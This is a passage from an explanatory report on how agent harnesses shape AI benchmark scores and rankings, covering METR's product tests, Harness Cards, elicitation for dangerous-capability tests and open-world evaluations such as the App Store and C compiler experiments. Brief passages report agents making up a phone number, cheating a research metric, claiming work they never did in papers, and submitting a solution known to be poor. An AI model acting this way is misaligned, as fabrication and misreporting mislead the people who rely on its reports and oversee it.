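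The team had assumed "a loose coupling between models and scaffolds", so that one harness would work reasonably well for most models. It offers two guesses about why this assumption failed. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The second guess doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.5 scored only 33% on the leaderboard in the general-purpose harness, which lacks those instructions. Both harnesses in which it did badly use the smolagents library, which could also be the cause. No one has published runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

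A test by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found the opposite. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It normally uses one of two harnesses of its own, either a plain ReAct loop or Triframe, which has copies of the model suggest and rate several possible actions before it carries one out. Critics suspected that these harnesses understate what the models can do, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into their coding products.

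*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on METR's tasks and compared the results with earlier runs in METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. The products did no better than the harnesses. When the results were repeatedly resampled to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its estimated time horizon.

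The transcripts suggest why products might lose their advantage in a test. Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person to check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Running a product in an automated test therefore doesn't reproduce the way people use it, which weakens the argument from realism.

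The METR test has two limits. It used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex, so it is a poor test of whether training a model for a particular harness improves its performance there. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double. METR also compared the products with a different simple harness for each model, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and preliminary measurements suggest that each model does better in the one it was given. The result shows that a simple harness can match a company's product, but not that the same simple harness will suit every model.

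### What developers should disclose

If the right harness depends on the model, evaluators can at least report which harness they used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that models should not be compared without this information. They limit the argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, since a much stronger model will win in almost any harness.

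They describe an agent as a loop. At step *t*, let *s<sub>t</sub>* be everything on record so far. The harness selects and arranges part of it, *c*(*s<sub>t</sub>*), and the model chooses its next action from that alone:

*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π(· | *c*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)),

where π stands for the model's probabilities over possible actions. The harness carries out the action, decides what to keep of the result, and the loop repeats. If the harness drops an error message, the model cannot respond to it, however capable it is. They write the score as *B*(*M*, *H*), where *M* is again the model and *H* the harness.

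Zhang and colleagues accept two protocols for comparing models, a fixed-harness protocol and a factorial protocol, which tests every model in every harness. The smallest factorial test has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, marking and stopping rules throughout. Suppose model A beats model B by five points in both harnesses, and both models gain ten points when they move from one harness to the other. The model then accounts for a difference of five points and the harness for ten. If A wins in one harness and B wins in the other, the results don't justify a general claim about which model is better. Factorial tests need not be expensive. The team's own test of three models in three harnesses, which found that the harness mattered more than the model, ran 100 coding tasks twice for each pairing and cost about $216.

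They reject comparisons between scores from harnesses that nobody has described. To prevent these, they want every submission to a leaderboard to include a "Harness Card" with seven parts. They fill one in for the most elaborate harness in their grid:

| Part | What developers should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its access to files and the network, limits on time and steps, how marking starts | Isolated container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
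| Tools | Which tools exist, how the harness describes and selects them, how it reports errors and which ones it retries, whether any tools are hidden from the model | Only tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; errors in a set form |
| Context | How much text the model receives and in what order, what the harness summarises, looks up or stores | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; five relevant earlier steps |
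| Scheduling | The main loop, when it stops, when it retries, delegates or undoes work | Three attempts with growing waits; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can examine failures afterwards | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | How the harness reads and checks the model's output, including any tests or self-checks | Self-check at every step; full check of output; detection of repeated actions |
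| Governance | What the agent may do, how the harness protects passwords and other secrets, when a person must approve an action | A list of permitted tools |

The card lets developers use any harness. Zhang and colleagues object to a compulsory standard because it would build in choices that suit some models and would hide real improvements in harness design. They also doubt that companies would follow one, since companies compete partly on their harnesses. They agree with critics that separating the model from the harness is artificial when buying a product, because buyers get both, but not when ranking models.

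Disclosure lets people repeat a test, but it won't by itself explain a gap in scores. If two completed cards differ in all seven parts, a reader can't tell which difference mattered, as in the question about the football coach's school. The card would be most useful if other people used it to run the combinations that haven't been tested.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

The choice of harness has more serious consequences when the question is whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with other tools, instructions or budgets. Attackers can choose their own harness, so the relevant figure is the highest value of *B*(*M*, *H*) across all the harnesses they could build or obtain. The score in one standard harness, if attackers could use it too, may equal that maximum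 or fall below it, so a low score can give false reassurance. OpenAI's and UK AISI's results improved in tests with better memory handling or a larger budget, which shows that the shortfall can be large.

Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as improving prompts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved results by as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would. The institute's staff work from a checklist that requires a baseline and a pilot study, and they write up failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also consider who the attacker might be, because a lone amateur can't build everything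 a well-funded group could.

Official guidance now calls for this kind of testing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Georgetown research centre CSET dates to July 2025, is voluntary but sets duties for companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least as good as the state of the art, minimises both underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model, and matches the abilities of likely misusers as well as the model's expected use. They are expected to adapt the harness and tools, among other things.

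NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators always mark outputs by the same criteria. It says that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on their purpose, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one. The guidance leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents, including NIST's draft, but says that many of its practices apply to agents.

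Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. NAAIMES warns of overfitting, in which an evaluator adjusts the prompts to suit the particular test questions and the improvement disappears on new ones. More reasoning effort does not always help either, and on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* it left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

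No evaluator can try every harness, so evaluators have to decide when to stop. METR (2024) proposed estimating what a moderate amount of further work would achieve without doing all of it. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily more work would fix them. For example, a failed hacking run might count as easy to fix if it ended because the model typed a command in the wrong form, but probably not if the model never found the weakness in the system. The method saves a lot of engineering, but its result depends on the evaluator's judgement about untried fixes.

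### The reply from supporters of fixed tools

Supporters of fixed tools can accept most of this and still object to using tuned agents to compare models. If two models are equally good, but one company has fifty engineers improving its harness and the other has two, the company with fifty will probably get the higher score. Readers may then credit its model with the work of its engineers. The *CORE-Bench is solved* post recognises a related problem: a company that makes both the model and the harness can train each to fit the other, which independent harness developers can't do.

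A larger team can also try more harnesses and publish only the best result. Suppose a team tests 20 harnesses on 100 tasks, and each harness has a true success rate of 50%. If all the attempts were independent, the best harness would score about 59% by luck alone. A Harness Card for the winner would be accurate but would not mention the other 19. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not address such selection. Reporting every attempt, as NAAIMES recommends when evaluators refine their methods, would expose it, and a final test on tasks the team has never seen would remove most of the false gain.

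The objection matters less to a buyer, who benefits from good engineering no matter who paid for it. METR's result also suggests that a large team may have less of an advantage than people assume, at least on tasks that an agent does alone.

In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a company that wants to release a model may prefer a low score, and it can get one by putting little effort into the harness. Requiring every company to use the same simple tools would prevent unequal effort but could leave all of their scores too low. METR favours active elicitation partly because it makes these tests harder to game. Active elicitation works best when the people doing it have no stake in the result.

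## The case for open-ended tasks in real settings

Good elicitation takes money and staff time, and few evaluators can afford much of it for each of several hundred benchmark tasks. Some therefore run only one or two tasks and spend heavily on those. They give an agent a long job in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and then closely read the record of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. Kapoor also worked on *AI Agents That Matter* and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, so his doubts about benchmarks come from long experience running them. He and his co-authors want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

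### Scores that run too high and too low

A program can mark a task only if someone has defined exactly what counts as success. A developer can then use the same definition for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high marks. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, also supports this kind of training. Keeping the test tasks out of training helps only partly, because the practice tasks may closely resemble them. A model can therefore become very good at benchmark-style tasks without becoming equally good at the work they are meant to represent.

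In an experiment by Anthropic, agents did alignment research on a problem with a measurable outcome. The company concluded that automating research of this kind is already practical. The agents also found ways to cheat the measure that the researchers had not anticipated.

Scores can also be too low. An agent that can do a task on a website may fail because the site shows it a CAPTCHA or limits its requests. A person can solve the CAPTCHA when the test has a single task, but nobody will do that for hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out. Open-world tasks are also expensive to run. One of the best-known evaluations of this kind cost about $20,000, and a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million for one run of one model. Benchmark designers therefore choose shorter tasks and lower caps.

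Kapoor and colleagues also want to measure the most an agent can do with a generous budget and some help, whereas a benchmark estimates its average success rate. What agents can do today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common, and regulators and companies could benefit from early warning. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities use similar reasoning.

Benchmarks are hard to repair. Many flaws become apparent only when a stronger model finds a shortcut that the designers had not thought of. The designers then have to release a corrected version, which can take months, and rerun the older models on it to preserve the comparison over time that the benchmark was meant to provide.

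### Five levels of evaluation

An essay version of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues arranges evaluations in five levels, from the cheapest and simplest to the most laborious:

| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | MMLU, GPQA | People rarely use a model by asking it multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Conversations are short |
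| Agent benchmarks marked on the outcome | SWE-bench, WebArena | The score leaves out how the agent got there |
| Agent benchmarks with analysis of the logs | METR's time horizon, UK AISI's transcript analysis | Tasks are set in advance, in a closed environment |
| Open-world evaluations | The C compiler, the App Store experiment | Results are hard to reproduce or compare |

They use five dimensions to decide whether a test belongs at the last level. *Openness* is whether the agent works among live users, services or platforms. *Complexity and duration* is whether the job would take a person days or weeks. The *number of tasks* should be small enough for close inspection. *Human intervention* is whether people may step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle. The *method of evaluation* is whether the result depends mainly on reading the logs or on an average score.

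No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Anthropic's C compiler experiment ran in a closed environment, but it counts as open-world because it was one long task that people judged qualitatively. A set of tasks can also change level when the grading changes. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but people commonly report results from a version that a model grades. An evaluator can therefore adopt some of the dimensions without the rest.

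### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published on Apple's App Store. The coding was meant to be easy. The team wanted to know whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy, such as obtaining signing certificates, putting a privacy policy on a public web page, filling in compliance forms and dealing with Apple's reviewers.

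The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can use a browser and run for days. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The team told it that this was an evaluation, that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and that it could freely hand over chores such as CAPTCHAs. The set-up took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. The team did two dry runs, stopping before anything was submitted to Apple, and fixed the faults they found in the set-up.

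In the real run, the agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. Apple's requirements, such as a block on simulated clicks in security dialogs, caused three interventions, and a crash of OpenClaw caused another. The team blamed only the fifth on the agent, which could not find login details it had received earlier. When it asked for help, a team member suggested using the same details again. The agent searched its memory but never tried to log in. It found an access key still stored in the expected hidden location and used it to resume checking on the review.

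The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, and later acknowledged that this made the run much more expensive. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to keep shorter daily notes and to give the checks to subagents, which did not have to reread the whole history. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

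The team also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using the range reserved for fiction. The agent had asked for help with the login details, so it evidently could have asked for a phone number too. The team suspects that its warning about avoidable requests may have encouraged the agent to make one up. Apple accepted both the number and the app, even though the app's sound switch did nothing and a store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. A program that checked only whether the app was live would have recorded a success and missed these problems.

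One success shows that an agent can publish an app but is very weak evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate could still pass a single trial. This uncertainty matters less than usual for the team's main worry, a flood of automated submissions, because at $25 an attempt even that agent would cost a spammer about $500 in model fees for each published app. The team warned Apple four weeks before making the results public. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

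### The C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, conducted the $20,000 experiment. In February 2026 he had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into something a machine can run. After two weeks, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding set of compiler tests. Its output was less efficient than that of GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. When the code reached around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

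Some readers saw months of expert work done in days. Others pointed to an early complaint that the compiler could not handle "hello world", the first program most beginners write. Kapoor and colleagues think the two groups were judging different things because the write-up did not make clear what the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified job, but weaker evidence that they can produce software fit for use. The 99% figure came from automatically graded tests.

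Poor reporting can make such a result almost impossible to interpret. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what counted as human help. Google had not released the code or the logs either, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. The CRUX team wants evaluators to state what they are measuring, record every intervention, publish logs and costs, do dry runs, and monitor the agent as it works.

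### A later experiment on AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

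They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they were much worse at judging their own research. They tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and wrote up the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

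Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen.

The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw similar failures, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The repeat makes a fault peculiar to OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but because it changed both the model and the harness, it can't separate their effects. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They plan to repeat the work with newer models and more papers. *AI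 agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay, says they are interested in recruiting collaborators who disagree with them.

### What the authors concede

Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, since two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Nobody can reproduce a run exactly, and the internet changes, so an agent that attempts to write a C compiler next year may find Carlini's online. Human help makes the results harder to interpret, and deciding which help to excuse takes judgement. For example, the team counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, and in the research experiment it gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Close reading of the logs is also incomplete, because those from a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

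*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation in their agents' two final papers. If 84% of papers fail and the failures are independent, two clean papers in a row would occur only about 2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause could be the models, the subjects, the strictness of the check or the instructions, since Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five false reports. Two papers from a different set-up are not enough to determine which of these is responsible.

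### Does standardisation itself limit validity?

Kapoor and colleagues accept the loss of reproducibility because they argue that standardisation "is part of what limits benchmark construct validity at the frontier". Their evidence supports this much better for some kinds of standardisation than for others.

Budgets per task are low mostly because evaluations include many tasks. An evaluator could standardise a test with five tasks and allow every model $1,000 for each. Evaluators can also standardise help with CAPTCHAs by having a person solve them for every model.

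Training to the test is a danger wherever success is easy to check, including in real settings. Apple either approves an app or rejects it, and it approved one with a broken sound switch. If developers trained agents to get apps approved, the first CRUX experiment would lose much of its value, though such training would be slow because each decision takes days. Open-world evaluations are protected largely because each one is new, and benchmark designers can get some of the same protection by writing new tasks and keeping them private.

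The claim is most convincing when the job includes working out what counts as success. A researcher has to decide which evidence would answer a question and when an approach has failed. If the evaluator supplies a metric in advance, the agent no longer has to make those decisions, which the agents in the research experiment made badly.

Supporters of controlled tests can reasonably reply that tasks can be made messier while the conditions stay fixed. The foundation behind OpenClaw did this in November 2026 with ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents receive short requests and have to work through realistic clutter such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. On average, even agents with leading models fail to complete four tasks in ten. *Into the Unknown* goes further and standardises the marking of open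 research by having scientists state in advance the conditions that a good paper must meet. A paper could meet them all and still be dull, but they make it possible to give nine agents the same test.

Fixed conditions also make repetition possible. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which checks the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether it can do a task 20 times in a row. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all 20 only about 12% of the time. The same agent would probably pass a single open-world run and look dependable.

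A controlled test cannot easily catch a problem its designers never thought to check for, and few would have written a check for fictional phone numbers. Now that the CRUX team has found this problem, an evaluator could build a form that requires a phone number the agent doesn't have, run the test 100 times with each model, and count how often the agent asks for the number and how often it makes one up.

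## Do model rankings survive a change of tools and harness?

An evaluator could give each model that form 100 times in one harness and rank the models by how often they make up a phone number. Someone else could repeat the test in another harness and get a different order. If that happened often, a fixed-harness protocol would mainly show which models suit the harness the evaluator chose.

### Rankings that changed

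The most striking reversal in UniACE is between OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) on τ-bench Retail, where the agent serves a shop's simulated customers. In the benchmark's own harness, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the shared harness, Zhu and colleagues got 28.7% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. After reading transcripts, they suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo's short tool calls ran immediately, while GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its calls or broke the required format. The original scores are published figures, so other things may have changed besides the harness. On the same benchmark's airline tasks, both models did better in the shared harness and GPT-4o stayed ahead, 44.0% to 38.0%.

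Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, also changed order in four of the seven parts of BFCL. In three of those parts, the models were within about two points of each other in one of the harnesses. In the fourth, Qwen fell from 81.3% to 37.5% while Gemini rose from 75.0% to 81.3%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so this part probably has only 16 questions, which would make Qwen's original lead a single question.

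Zhang and colleagues compared leaderboard scores from March 2026 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. In a standard harness called SEAL, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. The comparison doesn't include the other five models in Claude Code, so it can't show whether the six would change places there. A leaderboard that mixes harnesses could still mislead, because a gain of 9.5 points would lift the lowest of the six above the highest.

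They also cite a search tool that reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. The tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to each model's score, so if both models had it, their scores must have been nearly equal without it.

The live-website tests on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which use the Online Mind2Web benchmark, are a clearer case. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a harness that automates a browser, while OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored within two points of each other, but the Claude runs cost $1,577 and the GPT-5 runs cost $171.

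Newer models also change rank between harnesses. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, gives scores for the same models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 led the Chinese model GLM-5.1 by 92.3% to 78.5% in Claude Code but trailed it by 69.8% to 78.1% in Codex. GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one point across all four harnesses. An evaluator who adopted Codex as the standard harness would be running Anthropic's model in OpenAI's product, which few people would choose to do.

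### Three models in three harnesses

Most of these comparisons use harnesses that different teams built for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues varied the harness deliberately in their factorial test of three models in three harnesses. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost equal. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness.

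The minimal harness keeps the whole history in order, uses long tool descriptions and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises older steps, looks up relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries some failed calls. The full harness, shown in the Harness Card example, adds self-checks and error recovery.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
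| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model came first in each of the three harnesses. The variance of a model's scores across harnesses averaged 18.48 squared percentage points, 7.8 times the average variance across models within a harness (2.37). Each of the three pairs of models can be compared across three pairs of harnesses, and the models changed order in six of these nine comparisons.

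That count suggests more instability in the rankings than the data can support. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The other three depend on leads of two to five points, which could also be due to chance with only 100 tasks. The evidence that better harnesses improve performance is stronger, because all three models improved at each step in both sets of runs.

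The ratio of 7.8 also depends heavily on which models and harnesses the experiment included. The variance between models is low when their scores are nearly equal, and a harness that never retries a failed call leaves plenty of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

The last step, from the improved to the full harness, added 9.0 points for GLM-5.1 but only 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. In the logs, the full harness often caught failed edits, or test commands that had tested nothing, before the model submitted its work. Zhang and colleagues expect such checks to help most when a model is often wrongly confident that it has finished. A harness without them would make that model look worse relative to other models.

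### Small differences between working products

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much less variation in scores. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The tasks, tests, time limit and most of the system prompt were the same, but each harness kept its own tools, way of managing text and retry rules.

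Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Qwen therefore stayed ahead in all three, and switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by at most eight points. The 95% interval for that eight-point difference ran from zero to 18 points, and the intervals for all the smaller differences included zero.

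Token use varied far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. When both ran Qwen, for example, OpenCode used 1.15 million and Goose used 28,000. The two harnesses took a similar number of turns, so Vats and Golev attribute the gap mainly to the amount of text in each turn, and perhaps partly to differences in how the harnesses count tokens.

Differences in how tokens are counted may explain much of the 40-fold ratio. Goose's reported total works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn. A model normally has to receive its instructions and the earlier steps again at every turn, which should take far more than 750 tokens in a long coding task, so Goose may be leaving this repeated text out of its total. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose reports a total, but that doesn't show what the total includes.

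A later study has better evidence on both scores and costs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Each harness had the highest score for two of the models, and two harnesses tied for the highest score on the seventh.

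The average number of those 45 tasks that four of the models solved gives a good idea of what happened to the rankings:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |

Of the seven models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored lowest in every harness. HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tied in Claude Code. In two other harnesses they were 4.5 tasks apart, with a different model ahead each time.

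On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons between harnesses. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. Many of its replies hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue a reply that has been cut short. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

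Runta, a company that sells computing environments for agents, published a wider comparison of harnesses with a single model, Kimi K3. Across 12 configurations, the median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34. The pass rate ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%, a difference of five tasks out of the 30 in each configuration. If identical reruns changed 13% of outcomes here, as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the pass rates of 12 copies of the same harness would typically spread over about 15 percentage points, so the order of the harnesses in Runta's table may be mostly luck.

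### How both findings can hold

Most of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because Zhang and colleagues started from a poor harness that lacked basic features, whereas Vats and Golev used three products that people already rely on for coding. Between the improved and full harnesses, the models in the factorial experiment gained 1.5 to 9 points, close to the range of zero to eight in Vats and Golev's study.

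Small samples account for some of the rest, because a difference that is "within error" on 50 tasks could still be large. For MiniMax, the interval from zero to 18 points includes the 8.5-point gain that GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 made from the minimal to the full harness.

Harnesses with the same overall pass rate can also differ on particular kinds of task. In Vats and Golev's results, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had the same overall pass rates, but when the task was to write a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time and the other two harnesses 38%. This difference might not recur, because it comes from only 16 attempts per harness, and Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solved in one run were different from those it alone solved in the next.

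Whether the model or the harness appears to matter more can also depend on which models are tested. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran 107 medical tasks three times for every pairing of five models with five harnesses. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in outcomes and the harness for 12%. Another 12% came from the interaction between the two, which is how much better or worse particular models did in particular harnesses than their averages would predict. The remaining 18% was variation between runs. On one group of tasks, which tested memory, the harness variance was 0.64 times the model variance with all five models included, but 1.45 times with only the three main models.

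Other studies give mixed evidence. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the effects of models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the effects of harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ranked in the same order on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in their own companies' harnesses. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered test of five models in three harnesses, reported a 28-point gap between harnesses for a Claude Opus model on the harder questions.

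A change of harness can shift scores a lot without changing the ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on SWE-bench Verified Mini in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them was 22 points in either harness. To predict whether a ranking will hold, an evaluator needs to know how much the effect of the harness differs from model to model.

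### A formula for ranking reliability

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. A pupil's exam mark depends partly on which questions came up and who marked the paper. A strict examiner lowers everyone's marks without changing the order, but an examiner who likes one pupil's style can change the order. In an agent test, the models correspond to the pupils, the tasks to the questions, and the harnesses roughly to the examiners.

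The method divides the variation in results into parts and asks how much of it reflects lasting differences between models:

Ranking reliability = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>IM</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>MA</sub>/*n*<sub>a</sub> + σ²<sub>IMA,e</sub>/(*n*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>a</sub>))

Each σ² is a variance. M stands for model, I for item (a task) and A for agent, by which Hardy and colleagues mean the harness.

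- σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models that would remain if each had attempted every task of this kind in every harness of this kind.
- σ²<sub>IM</sub> measures how much models' relative performance changes from task to task.
- σ²<sub>MA</sub> measures how much it changes from harness to harness.
- σ²<sub>IMA,e</sub> covers everything else, including chance and effects peculiar to one model on one task in one harness.
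- *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tasks and *n*<sub>a</sub> the number of harnesses, assuming that every model attempts every task in every harness.

The variances are on a log-odds scale, where a success rate of 50% is 0 and a rate of about 73% is 1. The statistical model fixes σ²<sub>IMA,e</sub> at π²/3, or about 3.29. It has no term for a harness that makes every AI model better or worse by the same amount, since that would not change their order.

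Suppose that σ²<sub>M</sub>, σ²<sub>IM</sub> and σ²<sub>MA</sub> are all 1. These are invented values. With 50 tasks and one harness, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/1 + 3.29/50) = 1 / 2.086 = 0.48.

If the evaluator keeps adding tasks, the terms divided by *n*<sub>i</sub> shrink towards zero, but the full effect of the harness remains. Reliability can therefore never exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. With 50 tasks and four harnesses, it is

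1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/4 + 3.29/200) = 1 / 1.286 = 0.78.

The four-harness test takes 200 runs per model. Running 200 tasks in one harness instead would raise reliability only to 0.49. Running 12 tasks in each of four harnesses would give a reliability of 0.71 with only 48 runs per model.

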